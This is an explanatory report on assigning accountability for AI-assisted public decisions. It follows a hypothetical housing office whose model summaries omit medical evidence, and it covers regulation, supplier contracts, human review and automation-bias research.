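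ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, and outside bodies can certify compliance. According to *Artificial Impact*, the standard requires top management to assign responsibility for AI. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) cites one of its controls as a basis for checking that an organisation has defined and documented its oversight. A certificate can therefore show that roles exist, but it is weaker evidence that the people in them ever use their powers. Chaturvedi and colleagues add that there is little evidence on adoption, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

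Australia's federal government is more specific about whom to name. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, each agency has one or more accountable officials, who answer for carrying out the government's AI policy. Each AI use the policy covers also has an accountable owner, who assesses its impact, monitors it and repeats the assessment when necessary. The agency records the owner's name and email address in a register, which it sends to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

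The second role, an owner for each use of AI, is recent. An earlier version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* did not make those officials responsible for particular uses, so an agency could comply without anyone being responsible for a given tool. The APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, lists the owner for each use among the requirements of the December 2025 update.

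If one product has several uses, the Digital Transformation Agency lets an agency treat them as a single use at the highest level of risk or give each its own owner. Separate owners suit the housing office better, because under a single use, rewording a leaflet would need the same controls as recommending a refusal.

Australian bodies disagree about how many people to name. The federal standard lets agencies split ownership between business and technology areas and lets the chair of a body serve as the accountable official. In its own work, the Digital Transformation Agency gives each system an owner and each use of AI an executive sponsor, who share responsibility. The Australian Capital Territory Government's *DRAFT ACT AI Policy and Assurance Framework* would require four different people to serve as responsible officers for each eligible project.

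These arrangements can fit the rule of one owner per step if each person owns something distinct. In the housing office, the digital manager owns the configuration and the casework manager owns the recommendations, and either can halt a faulty recommendation without the other. Problems arise when two people share one power, because each can wait for the other to use it.

### Named senior managers in UK finance

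UK financial firms must do more than name an owner, because their regulator can act against a senior manager who fails to take "reasonable steps" in their own area of the business. This is part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which dates from 2016. According to the government's consultation response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), legislators wrote detailed duties into law because confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis.

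This also applies to AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a senior manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues who run IT or risk management. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* quotes David Geale of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), who told Parliament's Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm related to AI.

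What counts as a reasonable step is less clear. FD Capital describes the problem of a manager whose model changes every week and includes components the manager does not control. The law firm HCR Law asks whether a manager must understand a tool's more complex workings or only its general purpose and features. Linklaters reports that in January 2026 the Treasury Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year.

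The regime has changed little in response to AI. Reforms in April 2026 aimed to reduce paperwork while preserving individual accountability, according to the law firm Katten. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance left the regime for senior managers unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

The FCA published the guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October as a collection of good and poor practices. Governance and accountability is one of its three main areas, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle argued that the guidance shed little light on what the regulator expects. In November the FCA reminded firms that the business and its senior managers keep their duties even when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence)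 do the work, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

The regime does not cover a housing office, but it usefully places responsibility with senior managers, who usually control budgets, staffing and the choice of tools. A caseworker controls none of these. In the housing office, the head of housing has that power but does not yet own any step on the map.

### How maps fail

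Chaturvedi and colleagues write that deployments of language models "routinely lack a named accountable actor". Wraight (2026) reports in *Data Quality for AI Governance* that the FCA's October paper found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring in UK finance. Neither Chaturvedi and colleagues nor Wraight gives a figure for how many deployments or firms have a named owner. Chaturvedi and colleagues also find that allocating roles is well established in other fields, but that few studies have evaluated whether it works for AI.

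A map doesn't guarantee that anyone is accountable, since it may name a committee as the owner of a step. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that a committee can meet regularly without any record of its having changed a deployment decision. The office can ask for the last decision the committee changed. It can also phone the owner of each step and see whether one person agrees to answer for it.

Shared or missing owners are easy to overlook on a tidy form. The *AI Accountability Matrix*, an illustrative template for a tool that sorts customer-support requests, assigns the final release decision jointly to a "product owner" and a "governance owner". Its list of named people includes no product owner, yet its checklist records that every high-impact decision has a named owner. To catch such errors, someone has to trace each role in the map to a person.

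Some of the owners named on the map cannot stop the system. The simplest check is to ask the digital manager to switch the model off one afternoon, with caseworkers ready to work from files, and to time how long it takes. If he has to wait for the supplier or for permission from the head of housing, the map is wrong to show that he can stop the system himself. The delay matters because the model recommends about 21 more refusals each working day, and two or three of them are wrong.

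Staff may also use tools that the map does not cover, such as a chatbot on a personal account. Artificial Impact warns that requiring five sign-offs for each model encourages this, so a stricter map can leave the office knowing less about what its staff do. Signs of unapproved use include a case note that reads like a model's summary when the approved system has no record of producing one, and a fall in use of the approved tool while the number of applications stays the same. The office will learn more if staff can admit to using other tools without being punished, and it can then quickly approve a suitable tool and add it to the map.

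A map also goes out of date when the model changes. Suppose the supplier releases an update in June, and the new version no longer lists medical documents under their own heading. The digital manager's test results date from March, so they describe a model that the office no longer uses. Anyone can spot this by comparing the model version on the map with the one in the system's settings. The same check should cover owners who have left.

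### Tracing one wrong letter

The office can look for these faults with a tabletop exercise, in which the people on the map work through an invented failure together. The *AI Accountability Matrix* treats an appeal process that nobody has tried on realistic cases as an open gap, and proposes a tabletop review with sample appeals.

The housing office begins with the woman's refusal letter, which states that she supplied no medical evidence. The facilitator works backwards and asks each owner what they saw, what they could have done and how long they had.

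The casework manager signed the letter. The map required her to see the documents supporting the caseworker's reasons, but when the reason is that evidence is missing, there is no such document to see. She could have caught the error only by comparing the reasons with the list that intake staff made when the application arrived. The office therefore adds that list to the evidence she must see.

The caseworker had the file and the power to reject the summary. But her target of 25 files a day left 18 minutes for each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and she says reading a full file takes half an hour. She relied on the summary because she had little choice with that target.

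The intake supervisor can show that a clerk scanned the doctor's letter and listed it correctly. That leaves the digital manager, who could have set up the summary to account for every document on the intake list. He had the authority and the time, but he tested the updated model only for false statements, not for omissions. He is the person who most clearly could have prevented the office's letter. The office adds a test for omissions to his row.

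The head of housing set the target of 25 files a day when the office bought the model, and the casework manager enforces it, but nobody in the room owns it. The office adds a ninth row to the map, for workload. The head of housing owns it, can change targets and staffing, must see how long caseworkers spend on each file, and answers to the chief executive.

An exercise exposes a fault in the map if the trail ends with nobody, or with someone who lacked the power, evidence or time to act. The office can repeat it with the digital manager on leave, to see whether his deputy can switch off the model. Everyone in the meeting already knows that the letter is wrong and has time to think, so the exercise can show that somebody could have caught the error, but not that they would have on a busy afternoon.

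### Whether naming people hides the real cause

Critics of named ownership worry that it turns an organisation's failure into one employee's fault. Artificial Impact cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a person working with a machine can absorb the blame for its failure despite having little control over it. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The housing office's first map could have had the same effect, because it named the caseworker as owner of both the summary and the decision but omitted her target.

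Artificial Impact argues that a failure can have many causes and still need one person to respond to it. Its example is Zillow, an American property company whose home-buying business lost roughly $881 million in 2021. According to the paper, the pricing model set offers too high, staff overrode cautious estimates to meet growth targets, and leaders set the incentives. No single person caused all of this, but one person named as accountable would have had to explain the losses and act on them.

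Naming owners on an accountability map is defensible only if they have power over the causes assigned to them. Naming a caseworker who gets 18 minutes for a half-hour task makes her a "crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. But leaving her off the map would not protect her, because the office could still blame her after a complaint, and no document would show who set the target. If the map also shows who is responsible for workload, staffing and the choice of model, it is harder to blame only the most junior person involved.

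Learning from failures can also conflict with imposing consequences for them. Artificial Impact recommends blameless reviews, which look for faults in the system without seeking a culprit, because staff who fear punishment hide incidents. But accountability in Bovens's sense requires the possibility of consequences. The office can reduce the conflict by tying consequences to what each owner did with the powers they had. A caseworker who reports that she missed a doctor's letter should have nothing to fear, while a digital manager who skips the test required after an update should expect to answer for it. The UK's "reasonable steps" standard is similar, since a bad outcome alone does not put a senior manager in breach.

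## Dividing responsibility between the organisation and its AI suppliers

The housing office's digital manager can switch the model off, but he did not build it. If its summaries stop listing medical documents, he may not be able to find out why, because the cause could be at a company he has never dealt with. The accountability map names only people in the office, but whether they can answer for a decision depends partly on what the office's suppliers tell them.

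### What each company controls and knows

Offices often buy AI through an intermediary. A model maker trains the language model, an application vendor builds it into a product, such as casework software with a "summarise" button, and the office, known as the deployer, uses that product when making decisions. A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) describes a longer chain, from chip companies and data centres to the deployer's customers, but the model maker, vendor and deployer matter most when a refusal is wrong.

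| | Controls | Knows | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training, and the release and retirement of versions | Its own test results and what it changed between versions | Applicants' files, and often what the model is for |
| Application vendor | Hidden instructions to the model, how the software feeds files in, and often the model version | How the product works, and complaints from other customers | The training data and the reasons for a change in the model |
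| Housing office | Which decisions use the output, its own settings, and staff time | The files, the housing criteria and the results of appeals | The model's training and the vendor's instructions |

Suppose that after the June update, the summaries stop mentioning doctors' letters. The model maker may have trained the new version to write more briefly. The vendor may have reworded its instructions, or its software may cut long files short before the model reads them. The office's template may have lost a heading. Each fault would cause the same omission. The digital manager can check only the template himself. For the rest he needs the vendor, which may need the model maker. Even the model maker may be able to show only that the model's behaviour changed between versions, not why it left out a particular letter.

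The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) notes that the way a company releases a model can affect who should deal with its risks. An office that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers controls when the version changes, but it may have no supplier to call when something goes wrong.

An organisation that hands technical work to a supplier is still accountable for it. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that responsibility tends to stay with the organisation when an output takes a lot of work to verify or responsibility is hard to transfer. Both conditions hold when a housing office refuses an application, because checking a summary means reading the file, and the applicant will expect an answer from the office, whoever wrote the software. The argument is theoretical, illustrated with cases from fields such as law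 and auditing.

Hydari and Muzaffar also describe "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's decision rules move out of its official systems and into instructions for an AI agent. Those instructions may have no owner, version history or test record. The same could happen with a vendor's instructions. For example, an instruction for the model to keep medical details brief would work as a housing policy that no housing official had approved.

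### Provider and deployer duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, including systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services. The Act's preamble mentions housing assistance among these, so the housing office's recommendations would probably count as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task, and a vendor might argue that a tool that only summarises qualifies, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

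The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, test its accuracy, design it so that people can oversee it, and supply instructions that explain its limits. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the system in use. Both also have duties on logs and serious incidents.

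Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. The vendor can claim this information, but a housing office that only uses the vendor's product cannot.

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
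2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
3. It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

An office could meet the third condition without writing any code, for example by asking a general chat assistant to recommend which applicants to refuse. It could then become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it has no means of fulfilling. The original provider would normally have to help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

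A&O Shearman notes that it is unclear what counts as a "substantial" modification. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since offered a rough test for a related question, which is when someone who adapts a general-purpose model becomes its provider. This happens when the adaptation takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A vendor that adjusts a large model with a few thousand housing cases would use far less.

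In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, an office that wants instructions and limits from its vendor has to ask for them in the contract.

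### Colorado's documents, fault and indemnities

Under Colorado's Act, a developer must give each deployer:

- a statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them
- the system's known limitations, including when not to use it
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- the information the deployer needs for its own notices to affected people.

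The developer must also tell deployers about material updates "within a reasonable time". Release notes are enough if the developer alerts each deployer to them directly. The Colorado Act sets no number of days and does not require notice before an update goes live. It also exempts routine maintenance and bug fixes that do not materially affect the output. A vendor that sincerely considered the June update routine might therefore send nothing, though the Act also covers effects the vendor should have foreseen.

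These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured or contracted the system for consequential decisions. A company does not count as a developer if its component ends up in such a system without the company's actual knowledge. The housing office might therefore receive documents from its vendor but nothing from the model maker.

The Act also deals with liability, but only in claims of unlawful discrimination under state law. A court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to what each did wrong. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for, and the output materially influenced the decision. If a court awards $100,000 and finds the deployer 70% at fault and the developer 30%, their shares are $70,000 and $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the claimant could collect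 the full $100,000 from either. The Act does not create that right, although existing law may already provide it.

Contracts can't undo this division. A clause is void if it makes one party cover liability for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions, so a vendor could not require the deployer to pay the vendor's $30,000. There is an exception for a developer that supplied the required documents and whose customer used the system for something it was never meant to do. Either party may still buy insurance. In *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) advise businesses to review their AI contracts immediately because of this change.

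The woman whose doctor's letter was omitted would benefit from the Act's rules on fault and indemnities only if she could frame the omission as discrimination. She might be able to if the summaries regularly left out medical evidence, since that would harm disabled applicants most. If the model left out documents at random, those rules would not apply.

### Product liability in Europe

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is also liable for defects that its own updates introduce, so it could not defend itself by showing that the software worked when it was sold.

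The directive also helps claimants obtain evidence. Someone who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

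It is weak here because it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that the person did not use professionally. It does not cover losing a flat or discrimination. The woman could try to show that the damp flat had worsened her lungs because the software was defective, but she would have to deal with the fact that a caseworker made the decision.

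A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have gone further by covering claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 for lack of agreement. Claims outside product liability therefore still depend on each country's own rules about fault and proof.

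### A vendor as the employer's agent

An American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, tests whether existing discrimination law applies to suppliers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the recruitment-software company Workday in a California federal court in 2023. He alleged that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

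Workday argued that it was not the plaintiff's employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions. But federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was an agent because employers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She reasoned that employers could otherwise escape the law by handing their screening to a software company. She contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet, which only applies a filter the employer has chosen. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

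In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was an agent, and the judge can narrow or break up the group after hearing the evidence.

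The agency theory lets a claimant sue the vendor as well as the employer. It applies more readily to a vendor whose recommendations customers follow almost automatically than to one whose tool writes summaries. The rulings interpret employment statutes, so a housing applicant could use their reasoning only by analogy.

### Whether suppliers can pass the risk down in the UK

The UK has no general AI statute that divides these duties. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. The committee wrote that these deployers are often less powerful and badly placed to identify risks or prevent harm. Its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that UK laws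 apply mainly at the point of deployment. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an American campaign group, makes the same complaint about contracts between AI developers and business customers. A survey of signed contracts would better show how common the practice is.

The committee wants a law requiring everyone in the supply chain to take steps to prevent harm. Duties would be heavier for greater risks and for those with more influence over those risks. High-risk systems would also need approval before anyone supplied or deployed them. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee considers the EU's AI Act a useful starting point for these duties.

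The government's 14 November deadline to respond passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The government had earlier held that existing law is largely sufficient. In February the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs, and that developers must also obey data protection and equality laws. Pressure on the government has since grown. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety, and suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It was mainly concerned with the most capable models rather than office software.

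Suppliers argue that harm depends on how a system is used, which the deployer controls. *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation* (2025), from the trade group BSA, compares a developer to a bakery's egg supplier, who should not be liable if the bakery undercooks its pies. It accepts that developers should have duties of their own, but opposes liability for outcomes they took reasonable care to prevent. At the hearing *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said that responsibility "follows meaningful control". Rob Sherman of Meta thought a court would need to ask who was best placed to prevent the harm, and expected several parties to be involved in most cases.

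The suppliers are right about part of the housing case. No vendor set the target of 25 files a day or could have known that it left caseworkers too little time to read. A vendor also can't foresee every customer who uses a general assistant to decide who gets a home. But the egg comparison holds only if the buyer has a reliable way to make the product safe. A bakery can kill the germs by cooking the eggs thoroughly, whereas the housing office can't repair the model, and can fully check a summary only by doing the reading it bought the model to avoid.

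Microsoft's principle also assigns responsibility to suppliers when they change a product after selling it. The vendor, not the office, decided when to install the June update and so controlled the change. The office did control whether it tested the summaries afterwards, but it could test for the update's effects only if it knew about the update or tested regularly anyway.

### Contract terms that support the accountability map

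A contract can provide some of what the law does not yet guarantee. Suppose the vendor installed the June update without telling anyone, and the office learned of the fault when the woman appealed in September. In those three months, the new version would have recommended about 1,290 refusals. At the usual rate, 150 of them would be wrong, not counting any extra mistakes caused by the update.

| Term | What to ask for | What the office would have had |
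|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | Thirty days' written warning of changes to the model, hidden instructions or file handling, and the option to keep the old version meanwhile | Time in May to try the new version on closed cases, and a working system while the vendor fixed the fault |
| Access to logs | The version, instructions, input and output for each case, for as long as an applicant can appeal | Evidence of whether the doctor's letter reached the model, and the date the omissions began |
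| Help with appeals | A named contact who answers technical questions within five working days | A written account for the appeals officer of which documents the system processed in the woman's case |
| Incident notice | A warning within two working days of any fault that could affect the office, including one that another customer found | A chance to pause the summaries in July, if another landlord had noticed the omissions by then |
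| Audit | The right to test the system and inspect change records, directly or through an independent expert | A check on whether the vendor had tested for omissions, and whether its repair worked |

The contract should require the supplier to send each item to the person on the map who can act on it, rather than to a purchasing inbox. Notices of model changes should go to the digital manager and incident warnings to the risk manager, with their deputies copied in.

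In Europe and the UK, data protection law gives the office some of these rights. If the vendor handles applicants' data on the office's behalf, their contract must let the office audit that handling and require the vendor to help when people exercise their data rights. But the office's rights under this law concern personal data, so they may not entitle it to know why the model changed.

The vendor may be unable to agree to more, even if it wants to. A&O Shearman calls a company that builds on someone else's model the "squeezed middle", because its customers demand assurances that the model maker will not give it. The office should therefore ask how much notice the vendor receives. A promise of thirty days' notice means little if the model maker gives the vendor a week, unless the vendor can keep running the old version. A small office also has little bargaining power, although several landlords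 buying together might have more.

An office that can't get notice of changes can still look for their effects. The digital manager could choose 60 closed files that each contain a doctor's letter, run them through the system every week, and count the summaries that omit the letter. If an update made the model omit 5% of such letters, the chance of at least one omission among the 60 would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. One omission proves little if the old version also omitted a letter occasionally, so he would compare each week's count with earlier ones. This would reveal that something had changed, but he would still need the vendor's help to find out what.

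If the vendor refuses all five terms, the head of housing should decide whether to buy the product anyway and appear on the map as the owner of that decision. The digital manager can't answer for changes that nobody is required to tell him about.

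## Setting up human review of AI drafts and recommendations

Weekly tests on closed files can show the digital manager that the model has changed, but they don't help an applicant whose file a caseworker is deciding today. The applicant depends on a reviewer, the person who checks the model's output against the evidence before it takes effect. In the housing office, the reviewer is the caseworker on the file, who can reject both the summary and the recommendation.

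Reviewers can fail in two ways. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, draws on older research to distinguish errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. A caseworker makes an error of commission if he refuses an applicant because the model misread her payslip. If he never learns of a doctor's letter in the file because the model did not mention it, that is an error of omission, which is harder to prevent because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

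### What a reviewer needs

| Condition | In the housing office | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The primary evidence | The caseworker has the scanned file and the intake list open beside the summary | Logs of which documents she opened before deciding |
| Enough time | Half an hour if she has to read the whole file | Compare her target with the time a careful reading takes |
| Training | She practises on closed cases with known errors and learns which ones she missed | Her results on new practice cases |
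| Knowledge of the system's limits | The digital manager keeps a one-page note on what the model tends to get wrong | Ask her what the last update changed |
| Authority to override | She can decide against the recommendation without asking anyone | Look for overrides that a manager later reversed |
| No penalty for overriding | The extra time does not count against her target | Compare the appraisals of caseworkers who override often and rarely |

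Time is the condition the office is most likely to neglect, because it bought the model to save time. The other conditions are worth little without it. A caseworker with full authority to reject a recommendation won't do so if she has no time to find a reason. The head of housing, now listed on the accountability map as responsible for workload, therefore has more influence over the quality of review than anyone who trains the reviewers.

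### How four laws define human review

Under the test in California's privacy regulations, the reviewer must understand the output, weigh it with other relevant information and have authority to change the result. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the second part as a requirement to "review and analyze" both the output and the other information. The National Law Review interprets the test as requiring businesses to train their reviewers.

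A caseworker who reads only the summary would probably fail the second part of the test, since the file is clearly relevant. But the test sets no minimum review time and no method for establishing what the reviewer analysed. During the consultation, one commenter asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to clarify how it would evaluate human involvement in practice, especially in businesses with few staff. The agency replied that its definition was not overly broad, because it addressed a higher-risk use of the technology.

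The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR leads to a similar standard. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection regulators, quoted in lecture slides by the Dutch law professor Zwenne (2022), a decision about someone is not solely automated if a person reviews what is in effect the system's recommendation and takes other factors into account in the final decision. The slides add that the human's part must not be merely symbolic. A March 2025 draft from the Dutch regulator, summarised by the advertising trade publication PPC Land, goes further. It requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when a case warrants it, so granting it in a job description would not be enough.

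Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard because it does not give a caseworker more time or access to a missing letter.

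California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, covers employers that use automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on such a system. If it relies primarily on one, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if the human fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, although it could still dismiss the worker on other evidence.

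The bill's weak point is that the reviewer may corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. Someone who confirms that a low productivity score matches the productivity log may therefore have done enough, even if the log is wrong. An earlier version required an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final text does not, and it has no provisions on the reviewer's time or training. The rule on proof is stronger because once a worker shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the law.

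SB 947 covers cities and counties as employers, so a Californian housing office could not dismiss a caseworker solely because software scored her as too slow. This matters for human review because caseworkers who read files properly are likely to get the worst scores for speed. SB 947 gives no rights to housing applicants.

| | California privacy regulations | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
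| Evidence to consider | The output and other relevant information | Factors beyond the output | Enough to interpret the output correctly | Data behind the output, or other supporting information |
| Minimum time | None | None | None | None |
| Training or competence | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Expected in regulators' guidelines | Required of the deployer's overseers | Not mentioned |
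| Authority | To make or change the decision | To change the decision | To disregard or reverse the output | The employer can't use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate |
| Without adequate review | The rules on automated decisions apply | The restrictions on automated decisions apply | The organisation breaches the Act | $500 civil penalty per violation, and possible damages |

None of the four protects a reviewer from being penalised for overriding the machine.

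### Uber's fine for deactivating drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because nobody had reviewed decisions that ended drivers' income. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, it concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems flagged and suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives an example of suspected fraud in which the software flagged a driver for apparently taking needless detours to inflate the fare.

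The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these cases, rather than poor review by Uber's staff. The quoted words come from CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

Uber disputes the findings. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and a chance for drivers to contest a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, pointing out that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The authority accepts that Uber has stopped the penalised practices.

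Part of the disagreement may be about timing. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at the decisions "first". A review after a suspension can restore the account, but by then the driver has already lost income. The housing office would face the same problem if it ended a family's emergency accommodation in the morning and had a caseworker check the file in the afternoon.

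An earlier Uber case shows that human involvement may not be enough. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers who had challenged the company under the GDPR. According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, Uber argued that it had a human in the loop, but the court found on the facts that the reviews were only symbolic.

The legal standard could change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. In PPC Land's view, that text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct.

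### How often reviewers follow wrong advice

Legal tests assume that a person with the right powers will notice a bad output. The experiments described here give some idea of how often that happens, but none tested housing officers and several did not involve language models.

Doctors are a useful test of human review because they have expertise and reasons to be careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for doctors whose advice had no errors. Without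 an untrained group, the trial could not show whether the training helped, but it did not fully protect the doctors from being misled.

People may also do worse than the model they are checking. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants judged questions with two possible answers before and after seeing a language model's guess. One group saw only the guess and was right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Their judgement helped somewhat, since participants moved less towards the model's guess when it was wrong, but they also rejected correct guesses often enough to lose more accuracy than they gained.

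Experts who work with images defer to AI less often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected an initial mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. The paper reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%. This rate understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because in many of the 560 assessments the AI was right and could not have misled the experts.

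*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares military cadets with the general public, reports similar rates. Wrong advice led people to drop their first identification and adopt the AI's in 3.9% to 9.0% of cases, depending on the group. The paper notes that the study measured only errors of commission. Most of this evidence has the same limit, so it is of little use for predicting how a reviewer will do when the problem is a letter she has never seen.

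Experiments may also overstate automation bias among staff who care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine of the studies it collected and no evidence in four others. Those four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs, while many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake. This is encouraging for the housing office, but an expert in a short experiment is probably more alert than a caseworker on her twenty-fifth file of the day.

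The Home Office's asylum pilot also provides direct evidence that review can work. Specialists removed 9% of the summaries before caseworkers could use them, although that figure does not show how many faulty summaries they missed.

### What improves a reviewer's judgement

Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's view reduces over-reliance. The caseworker would read the file, note a provisional decision and its main reason, and then open the recommendation. If the two differed, she would recheck the evidence on that point. This method does not eliminate over-reliance, because the pathology experts also judged first and still abandoned 38 correct answers after seeing the AI's view.

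Its main drawback is that deciding first from the whole file takes half an hour, so the model saves little time. An office might try to save more by showing the caseworker the summary and hiding only the recommendation. That would keep the word "refuse" from swaying her, but she would still reach her provisional decision without seeing the doctor's letter.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, presumably because a fluent reason is persuasive whether or not it is right. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easy compared with doing the task alone. Linking each sentence of the summary to its source page should therefore help more than adding a paragraph on the model's reasoning. These links help the caseworker find false statements but not omissions, because an omitted document has no sentence to link from. To catch omissions,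 the software can check the summary against the intake list and show the caseworker any document the summary does not cite.

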